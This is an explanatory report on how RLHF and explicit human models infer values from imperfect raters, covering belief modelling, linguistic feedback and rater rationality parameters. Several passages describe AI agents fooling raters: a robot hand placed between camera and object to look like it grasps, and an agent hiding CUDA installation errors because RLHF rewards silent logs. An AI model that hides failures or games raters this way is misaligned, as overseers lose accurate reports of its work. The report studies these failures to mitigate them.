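A developer might avoid using a wrong human model by learning the model from tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did in their grids. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes this, and calls inference with a fixed human model highly brittle. The developer still has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes on tasks where nobody knows the reward.

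## Modelling what the overseer sees and believes

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand fooled the raters by ending up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth.

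These raters wanted the right thing, but they approved of what they mistakenly believed was a grasp. When a developer can improve the raters' view this easily, doing so is clearly the best fix, because nobody has to model their beliefs. Improving their view is much harder when an AI agent produces thousands of lines of logs that no rater will read. The alternative is to accept that raters see only part of what happened and to model what they conclude from that part.

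### Why RLHF favours what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what standard RLHF does in this situation. In their analysis, a rater sees part of what an agent did, forms a belief about how likely each full course of events is, and judges by the expected reward. Choices follow the Boltzmann rule, with expected rewards in place of actual ones:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(E[r | what the rater saw of A] − E[r | what the rater saw of B])), where E is the average under the rater's beliefs.

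Standard RLHF has no term for the belief, so it treats the rater as having seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks to the rater, and training then favours the policy that looks best on average. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same.)

In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, which needs them. The installation works half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages to hide a failure, but a hidden failure is worth one point less to the rater than an open one.

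The rater reads only the log. If it mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater thinks there's a 50% chance that the agent failed and hid the error, and a 50% chance that it never tried. The expected total is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If the log shows the error, the rater knows the total is −4. So a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks two points better than one that shows the error, although hiding a failure is actually one point worse than reporting it.

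| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

RLHF will select a policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the selected policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and that the rater overestimates it more.

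A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because hiding errors stops improving the agent's rating once the rater thinks a silent log is more than 5/6 likely to mean a hidden failure. But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value the silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it at −2.5, so RLHF now trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

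If the installation can succeed but works less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion will lead standard RLHF to the right policy in this example. With the same assumption about appearances, Lang and colleagues also prove more generally that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The same holds for DPO, which skips the separate reward model.

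Raters would judge more accurately if they knew how the agent behaves. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a log with no CUDA output can only mean that the attempt failed, and a rater who knew this would give the policy its true value of 3.0. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves is right on average, though they call this case unrealistic.

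An easier approximation is to show raters what the agent currently does before they compare anything, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends, but the effect in its human study was small. The 138 participants compared clips of a simulated car. Those who had first watched it crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had watched it drive well, but neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The study also concerned beliefs about how well the car would drive after training, whereas the problem with the silent log involves a belief about what has already happened.

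### Writing the belief into the training

A developer who knows what raters believe can put those beliefs into the training loss. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases, two with CUDA and two with NumPy, another software package. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The version with the correct beliefs chose the right policy in three, but in the CUDA example above it still chose a policy that hid the errors.

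It failed because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The rater's feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely. Both are actually worth 11, but values of 1 for an open success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed would produce exactly the same feedback, so no number of comparisons could rule them out. Under those values, trying CUDA with errors suppressed would be worth 8 and trying it openly would be worth −1.5.

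Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. One of the three successful cases also had some ambiguity, and they attribute its success to luck. The two NumPy cases had none. In them, a silent log could mean either that the agent had stopped early or that it had installed NumPy without reporting it. The other logs contain enough information to work out the value of stopping early, and the rater's reaction to the silent log is then enough to work out the value of the unreported success.

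So even a perfectly accurate belief model may not be enough. But when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs provably cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. This resembles the more hopeful of the results about misspecified human models.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. In their model, a belief assigns a probability to every possible course of events. Nobody thinks that way about a long log or could write such a belief down.

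### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

People probably think about a few properties of what they see, such as whether the code works or whether the hand has the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, rebuild the theory around such features. Their model has three ingredients: how strongly each feature is really present in what the AI did, how strongly the rater believes it is present, and how much the rater values it. Adding up over the features gives two totals:

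true reward = Σ (true strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

Both formulas are linear maps from the rater's values, the first to true rewards and the second to feedback. The developer has to know both maps. They can then search for values that would produce the feedback under the second map, and apply the first map to those values to get the true rewards.

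In the robot-hand case, the rater believed the hand was holding the ball. The model therefore attributes the approval to grasping and gives no reward when the hand is only in front of the ball.

In the coding example, a belief model would supply δ, the amount by which a confident tone raises the rater's belief that the code works. If δ is 0.5, the model attributes the confident answer's whole lead to correctness rather than tone. The accuracy of this attribution depends on the estimate of δ.

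### When the feedback is enough

Ambiguity remains if some change in the rater's values would change the true rewards without changing the feedback. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of the features that raters believe they see in the training examples. In practice, this condition requires raters to believe, at least sometimes, that each flaw that matters is present.

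They illustrate this with a rater who reviews code. One program has a security vulnerability that the rater misses, and the rater never suspects a vulnerability in the other programs either. The value assigned to a vulnerability therefore has no effect on any rating, so a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one does. Adding one program in which the rater notices a vulnerability solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the first one.

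Here is a smaller version with invented ratings:

| Program | What the rater believes about it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is valid | 2 |
| B | It is valid and simple | 3 |
| C | It is valid but has a vulnerability | −3 |

Program A has the same vulnerability as C. The developer infers from A that validity is worth 2, from B that simplicity is worth 1, and from C that a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer knows that A is vulnerable too, so can calculate its true score as 2 − 5 = −3. If the developer had assumed that the rater noticed everything, A and C would have looked equivalent, and the best fit would have given both about −0.5. Without C, the developer could not have told whether a vulnerability was worth −5, 0 or 5.

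This calculation works whether or not C is actually vulnerable. A false alarm reveals just as much about the rater's values, as long as the developer knows that the rater believed it. A developer could therefore learn how much a flaw matters to raters by telling them that a program has it, which is much easier than training them to find it.

These results assume that raters give each item a numerical score. Comparisons reveal only differences, and the rater believes all three programs are valid, so comparing them would show nothing about the value of validity. Lang and Forré acknowledge that their guarantee generally breaks when the feedback consists of comparisons, and say that experiments are needed to determine how much this matters. This gap is significant because most reward models learn from comparisons.

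### Belief models that only have to cover the true one

No developer will know a rater's features exactly, so Lang and Forré use a weaker condition, that the developer's belief model covers the rater's. One belief model covers another if, whatever values the rater might have, the first can reproduce both the feedback and the true rewards that follow from those values. If the developer's model covers the rater's and has no ambiguity, the developer will infer the right rewards, even if the model's features are quite different from the rater's.

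In their example, a rater watches a hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid from below. The rater wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A developer could describe the scene by exact positions and let each arrangement have its own value. This model covers the rater's model, but it leaves the reward function ambiguous. Mirror-image scenes look identical from below, so a reward function could add a point to one and subtract one from the other without changing the feedback. If the developer assumes that mirror images have equal values, the model still covers the rater's model and the ambiguity disappears.

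This example also shows a trade-off. A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. A developer who allows for more features and possible values is more likely to cover what the rater has in mind, but needs more varied feedback or stronger assumptions to determine the values.

For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network like those behind chatbots, and using the network's internal numbers as the features. The developer wouldn't have to name these features or translate them into the rater's concepts, but a linear translation would have to exist and match the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré think this is plausible partly because sparse autoencoders re-express a network's internal numbers as a few active features that people can often name.

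The developer would run one version of the network on what the rater saw and fit a weight for each of its internal numbers to predict the rater's feedback. The developer would then run a second version on the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to its internal numbers to compute the reward. A model with 4,096 internal numbers would need up to 4,096 suitably varied examples to determine the weights, which is small for a preference dataset. Finding examples of every important flaw that raters sometimes notice is probably harder.

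The first version must also have the same blind spots as the rater. This is fairly easy if the rater lacks information, because the developer can withhold the same information from the network. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only the information the rater had, and afterwards it receives all the available information.

Modelling the rater is much harder if the rater sees the code but doesn't recognise the vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and one finding they cite gives good reason to doubt it. Networks sometimes represent a statement internally as false while outputting it as true. So a network imitating a rater might describe the code as safe and still represent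 the vulnerability. The fitted weights could then credit the rater's approval to the vulnerability, which is the mistake the method was supposed to prevent.

### What an auditor gains, and what is missing

A belief model with named features gives an auditor specific claims to check. In the CUDA example, the claim is that raters think a silent log is 50% likely to mean a hidden failure. In the code example, the claim is that raters miss the vulnerability in program A and notice the one in C. Both claims could be false, and an auditor could test the second by giving raters programs with known vulnerabilities and counting how many they find.

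Much of this advantage disappears in the foundation-model version, whose features are thousands of unlabelled numbers. Lang and Forré suggest a test that might restore some of it. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder on the full-strength network and apply it to the version that imitates the rater. If a feature for vulnerabilities stopped activating on exactly the programs where real raters miss them, an auditor would have decent evidence that the imitation shares the raters' blind spots.

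Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, and they leave the proposal for others to test. In their experiments, Lang and colleagues used 28 pairs of short action sequences for each example and a simulated rater whose beliefs they chose themselves. With real raters, somebody would have to measure the beliefs, which would be a lot of work because people differ in what they notice and presumably become more suspicious as they learn an agent's habits.

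In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also question whether the approach will scale. They object that belief-model methods need someone to list the possible beliefs by hand, and that such lists don't transfer to open-ended agent tasks. They apply this objection to the 2024 analysis and to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which fine-tunes language models to deceive less in conversation. The objection seems right for the 2024 analysis, but the foundation-model proposal would avoid the handwritten list if it worked.

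Raters can also be wrong about the future. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who approve of an AI system's answer, act on it and are worse off as a result. It points out that Lang and colleagues' analysis stops at the end of the interaction. A rater may see everything an assistant wrote and still mispredict the results of following its advice, so a belief model for this case would have to include what the rater expects to happen.

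The hardest case is a flaw that nobody can detect. The developer could still describe such a flaw to raters and learn how much they would mind it. But to use their answers, the developer needs something that can recognise the flaw in the full record, and an auditor needs examples known to contain the flaw to measure how often raters miss it.

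## Accuracy and data needs in direct comparisons

Researchers can compare how accurately explicit human models and neural networks infer values by assigning values to people and checking whether each method recovers them. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) showed teachers what every object in a game was worth. The teachers then had to explain these values to a learner by chat, and the researchers could check each learner's conclusions against the true values.

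### Teaching by chat

The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect some of 20 coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the points. After each round, the teacher could send messages. In the first experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each, which produced 1,040 messages.

Teachers used praise or criticism in 63% of rounds ("Not a good move"). They described the objects in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and said what the learner should have done in 6% ("Top left would have been better").

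Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The "literal" model uses a standard program to score how positive a message is, and works out which objects the message is about. Praise is about whatever the learner just collected, and a description is about the objects it names. The model then runs a Bayesian linear regression, which looks for object values that would explain the sentiment:

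sentiment = Σ (share of the message about object type i) × (value of object type i) + noise

Each value has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5, so about 95% of the prior lies between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of only 0.5, so a single message outweighs the prior. For example, "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment score of 13 and moves the estimate for blue squares from 0 to 12.7.

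Praise is harder to interpret. Suppose the first message is "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17, and the learner has just collected three blue squares and one pink circle. The regression divides the credit in proportion to how many of each the learner collected, so it estimates blue squares at 19.8 and pink circles at 6.6. Nothing keeps these estimates within the true range. If the teacher was pleased about the pink circle, only later messages can correct the mistake.

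The "pragmatic" model adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a message names something without any sentiment, such as "pink circles", the model treats it as praise. It also assumes that people mention what matters, so it lowers the value of everything the message leaves out.

The third learner was a small neural network that took the words of a message and the objects collected, and predicted a value for each type of object. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds with known values, whereas the training data for reward models in RLHF never includes a true reward. In this respect, the network is closer to the one Shah and colleagues used to learn people's biases from tasks with known rewards.

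The researchers tested all three on replayed messages from the first experiment, and then with 148 new participants as live teachers. The scores are average percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic model | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Literal model | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human learner | – | 44.3 |

In a statistical analysis of both settings together, the pragmatic model beat the network by 11.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 19.4). The literal model led the network by 3.8 points (−4.3 to 11.8), and the two practically tied with live teachers, so an explicit human model was not enough by itself to beat the network. The pragmatic model differed from the literal one only in its two assumptions about how people talk, so its 7.8-point lead over the literal model (2.7 to 12.9) must come from those assumptions.

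The explicit models needed a lot of manual preparation. The researchers labelled 685 messages from pilot games to train a classifier that recognises the three kinds of feedback. They also wrote lists of words for each colour, shape and corner, so that "magenta" and "violet" would count as pink. This required knowing beforehand that colour and shape mattered. The network also benefited from some of this work, because the researchers used synonyms to rewrite its training rounds for all 36 ways of assigning values to objects.

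The network's result is probably weak evidence about current systems. The network had to learn English from 388 rounds, and it failed on descriptions like "yellow is bad" because negative descriptions were rare in its training data. A pretrained language model would not have these problems. Even this network did better when the researchers drew messages from many teachers instead of one. With descriptions alone, it scored 53.2, compared with 58.2 for the pragmatic model and 40.6 for the literal one.

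The teachers also saw exactly what each object was worth, so the experiment tests how well each method interprets language, but not whether it can separate a teacher's values from mistaken beliefs.

*How to talk so AI will learn*, a later paper by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, replaced the rules of thumb with an explicit model of a speaker who picks the message that would earn the listener the most reward. In the paper's simulations, instructions worked best when the listener had a single choice to make, and descriptions when it would face many choices alone. One description can therefore replace many instructions, provided the listener understands why the speaker chose it.

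### Getting more from each comparison

Assuming that people mention what matters can also reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to compare mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Participants also compared the mushrooms feature by feature and said which features mattered to their choice. If someone mentions only colour and smell, the method treats the other four features as irrelevant. It swaps those four between the two mushrooms in every combination and keeps the person's answer, which turns one comparison into as many as 16.

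In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this method needed fewer comparisons than standard Bradley–Terry training, especially when only a few features mattered. Participants didn't take significantly longer to answer, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results suggest that one extra question can replace many comparisons. But because participants supplied more information with each comparison and every reward model in the study was linear, the results aren't evidence that explicit models learn more than neural networks from the same signals.

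In the coding example, the extra question might also help with mistaken beliefs. A rater who treats tone as a clue would probably say that only correctness matters. The method would then swap the tones of the two answers and keep the rater's choice. Since the answers differ only in tone, the swapped pair contradicts the original, and the credit for tone cancels out. Unfortunately, the credit would also cancel out if the rater did value a confident tone but didn't realise it.

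### Goals from actions and instructions

People often give instructions that make sense only in light of what they are doing. Suppose someone in a maze wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of its own colour. The person takes a few steps and asks a robot, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys. CLIPS, a system by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, works out which one the person means as follows:

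1. For each gem, a planner computes how the person and the robot could best reach it together. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of the steps the person took.
2. CLIPS assumes that the person picks out a few important actions from this joint plan and turns them into a command, such as "hand me key 2, which is red".
3. A language model estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to use the words that the person used.
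4. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities for each gem and applies Bayes' rule. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems the person might want.

If the person's steps fit two gems equally well, but the request is ten times as likely under the plan for the first gem, the request raises that gem's share of the probability from 50% to 91%.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 such puzzles. They gave the same puzzles to 100 people and to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images:

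| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with the instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS with the actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A random guess would assign the true goal a probability of 0.25, and no method could reach 1 because some puzzles do not have enough information to determine the goal. In a simulated household with 25 further problems, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from instructions alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

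The advantage of combining both signals comes from structure, since the reduced versions had the same planner and the same list of goals. The gap between CLIPS and GPT-4V is much less informative, because CLIPS received the map in a formal language, while GPT-4V, a model from 2023, had to read it from a picture and saw no worked examples.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that GPT-4V may have struggled with spatial reasoning and planning several steps ahead. Language models have since become much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

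A later experiment nearly repeated the CLIPS test with a newer model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used 30 two-player puzzles of the same type and measured how well each system's judgments correlated with people's. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.81, the researchers' own explicit system 0.78 and GPT-4o 0.36. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. So by 2025 a general-purpose model without a built-in planner could agree with people about as well as an explicit model did on these puzzles. These correlations don't measure accuracy, however, and CLIPS was more accurate than the people it was compared with.

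### Language models that write the human model

Researchers had to write CLIPS's model of each world by hand. In LIRAS, a system by Ying and colleagues, a language model instead reads a description of the situation and writes a short program that specifies the possible actions, what the person can see, and which goals and costs they might have. It also translates the picture into the program's terms, one square at a time. An inverse planner then does the inference.

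The researchers compared LIRAS with o3, and also with a version that wrote the same programs but let the language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) answer the questions itself. The numbers are correlations with people's judgments:

| Task | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without the inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a student believes about food trucks | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Which food the student wants | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
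| How much an astronaut values packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| How costly the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gem puzzles where keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Two-player gem puzzles | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The last column is good evidence that inverse planning itself helps, at least with a small language model. Gemini could write a suitable model of the person but couldn't draw the right conclusions from it. The comparison with o3 is less fair, because the researchers chose the food-truck and astronaut tasks knowing that handmade explicit models already did well on them.

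*AutoToM* relies even more on a language model. GPT-4o selects the relevant variables (such as a goal or a belief), suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM's first model leaves out Kavya's action and gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal, which help because a florist who knew about the damage would be unlikely to use those roses.

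Across five benchmarks of theory of mind (inferring what someone believes or wants), AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. When the researchers specified the models by hand, accuracy was 82.7%, so choosing the variables automatically lowered it by only 1.8 percentage points.

AutoToM's rule for when to stop adding variables is more worrying because it doesn't check whether a model's confidence is justified. It gives higher scores to models with confident answers and subtracts a small penalty for each extra variable. In the coding example, after a hundred choices, a model with only a goal variable would assign a very high probability to the rater liking a confident tone. AutoToM might then stop before adding a variable for the rater's beliefs. The variables have readable names, but the probabilities come from GPT-4o, so an auditor would have to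 test those separately.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, also had a language model supply the possible explanations and the probability of each action under them. They tested it on questions about the goals of a person searching an apartment:

| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with inverse planning | People |
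|---|---|---|---|
| The person's belief is true | 48.0% | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| The person's belief is false | 42.7% | 46.6% | 76.7% |
| The person has just updated a belief | 2.7% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| The question is about a future goal | 42.7% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| All questions | 34.0% | 67.5% | 74.0% |

The overall score doubled, but more than half of the gain came from questions about updated beliefs. The method barely helped on questions about false beliefs, which are the hard case for separating values from mistakes. BIP-ALM, an older system with a hand-built model, scored 68.0% on the false-belief questions.

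Gelpí and colleagues also found that having a program do the final Bayesian calculation was clearly better for some smaller language models but made no difference for GPT-4o. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that newer models can calculate exact posteriors in simple problems when they reason step by step. In a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the right model but made up the output of a simulation it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it got the posterior right. A strong language model may therefore be able to do its own Bayesian inference if it can run code.

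It's less clear that imposing a structure helps reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o keep four guesses about a person's thoughts, in ordinary language, and weight them by how well they explained each action. With this method, GPT-4o scored 76.0% on a set of questions about true and false beliefs, compared with 73.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On questions about a person searching an apartment, o1 scored 76.5% and GPT-4o with the weighted guesses scored 69.0%. The gap was larger on the subset about the person's goals, where o1 scored up to 60.2% and GPT-4o with the weighted guesses scored 42.9%. These goal questions are the closest to inferring values. Both models are now old, and reasoning models have improved a lot since.

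### Building houses with 10^400 possible goals

All the explicit models so far chose between a handful of goals or values. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, but earlier work of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

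The house-building task is an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. Training takes place in simulation, where a model of a human stands in for the person and the program has the correct house design.

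The researchers tried several human models and compared them with real players:

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal (close to the Boltzmann rule) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Planner that maximises reward | 6.9 | 100% |
| Network that imitates people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

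The model closest to the Boltzmann rule, the usual choice in explicit human models, was by far the worst at predicting people, and it built much faster than people did. The researchers chose the combination of imitation and planning, which they trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The assistant therefore needed little human data, but it also needed a great deal of simulated practice and a collection of houses to practise on.

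Real players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had only learned to imitate the expert. The imitating assistant is a weak baseline because it never practised with a simulated person. A fairer comparison is with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained with the same simulated person but did not separately predict the goal. It built at best 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. This gain comes from AssistanceZero's structure, and it occurs even when the space of possible goals is very large.

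Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a single move to the left was better than a move up. The result also gives only limited support to interpretable human models. An auditor could usefully check which house the assistant expects the person to build, but the assumptions linking actions to goals depend on an imitation network that, like a black-box reward model, people can't interpret.

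The researchers suggest using assistance games to train language models. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the program should pass, some of them hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then lose reward for bugs that the user never notices. This would remove the incentive to sound confident about broken code, but only for tasks where someone can write the tests.

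### Where learned reward models have no explicit rival

Every explicit system here had help that a chatbot developer wouldn't have. CLIPS had a complete list of goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method of checking every possibility breaks down when there are too many. LIRAS had to be given the available actions and the rules. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that BIP-ALM and a similar system, LIMP, assume that people's goals concern the locations of household objects. AutoToM avoids most of these restrictions, but it answers questions about people in short stories and doesn't produce a reward that could train a policy. Each answer also takes several calls to a language model, and RLHF needs a score for every answer the policy tries.

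None of these experiments used comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions, which are the data most reward models learn from. For tasks such as scoring an essay or an apology to a customer, the closest explicit alternatives to learned reward models are regressions on named features. A later section covers their accuracy. Some newer methods add one psychological factor to a reward model, such as how long raters take to choose.

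Existing methods would allow a fairer test. Researchers could assign values to raters, as Sumers and colleagues did, and pay them according to whether they pick working code. The raters would compare answers without seeing the test results. Researchers could then train both a standard reward model and an explicit model built with a current language model on the same comparisons, and measure how much value each one wrongly assigns to a confident tone.

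## Adding rater psychology to learned reward models

No explicit model can yet replace the neural network for scoring essays or apologies, but developers can train the network with a more realistic model of the rater. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula and set β to 1 for every rater and comparison. Some recent methods let β vary, and others also use the time a rater takes to choose.

### A setting for each rater

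The simplest change is to give each rater their own β, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* does. The method keeps β between −1 and 1, which makes it easy to interpret, and finds careless raters without test questions with known answers. But it compares each rater with the others, so it can't detect a mistake that most of them share. If only one rater noticed a security hole, that rater would look unreliable.

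Raters also use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices and then fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 raters, a slope and an offset:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

The method pulls each rater's offset and slope towards the average, and pulls harder when the rater has given few ratings. This reduced the typical error on new ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the offsets, and it appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards, so it mainly reflects that some people score everything high. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater prefers stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope can't change the order of the answers. The offsets and slopes are easy to interpret, but they describe how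 people use a rating scale more than what they value.

### A setting for each judgment

Careful raters can still get particular questions wrong. If you tell people that Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, most will say she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller. That's impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

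Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set β separately for each judgment. A language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where the logistic function is the same as σ. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost a switch. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

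Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model puts the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge assigns a D of 0.5 to the three biased choices and 0.3 to the sound one, the best fit puts the sound answer 2.6 points ahead.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased option for each question with the most biased one, and simulated raters who picked the biased option three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model:

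| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| β varies with the judge's estimate | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1, which makes sense because a fixed β only rescales the reward. With five biased labels for each sound one, the method still reached 53.5%.

The improvement depended heavily on the judge, a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2 Thinking, was right 98% of the time on a smaller dataset. There, the trained model answered 49.2% of questions correctly on a test of only 21 questions, compared with about 10% for a fixed β.

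Today's best models would probably recognise most of these biases. But they are textbook biases, and the trained model only had to answer "A" or "B", so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge can spot the mistakes that real raters make about long answers.

### How much of the result comes from the judge

Horter and colleagues also tried setting β according to how likely the question was to bias the rater, regardless of which answer the rater chose. On the smaller dataset, this scored 9.4%, slightly below the fixed β. If β is the same for both answers, three biased labels still outweigh one sound label.

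The method works only when β depends on the answer the rater picked. The judge's estimate of β is then close to a verdict on which answer is better. For the larger dataset, the prompt asked the judge which of the two answers was more biased. β is supposed to describe the rater, but here it mostly reflects the judge's opinion of the answers. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so it's unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed.

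This correction can go wrong in the coding example, where the standard reward model gives a confident tone one point. Suppose a suspicious judge assigns a D of 0.5 to choices of the confident answer and 0.3 to choices of the hesitant one. The best fit now puts the hesitant answer 2.7 points ahead. If the raters care only about working code, tone should get no credit, so the correction has replaced a one-point error with a 2.7-point error in the opposite direction. This happens because the correction discounts the evidence on one side only. That is fine for a question with one right answer, but not for qualities such as tone or length, which may deserve no credit either way.

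The judge also needs checking. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that Mistral scored backwards, then reversed its scores for those. This takes only 580 examples for 29 biases. But 20 examples measure accuracy near 50% with a standard error of about 11 points, so they can identify a judge that is usually backwards but not one that is slightly worse than chance. Mistakes can have a large effect. If the judge swapped its two estimates in the example with four raters, the biased answer's lead would grow from 1.1 points to 4.9.

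The judge may also share the raters' biases, since language models learn from human text and human feedback. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer answers stated without a hedge, and a judge with the same preference might see nothing wrong with choosing them. (Overriding people's choices can also be paternalistic, an objection that a later section takes up.)

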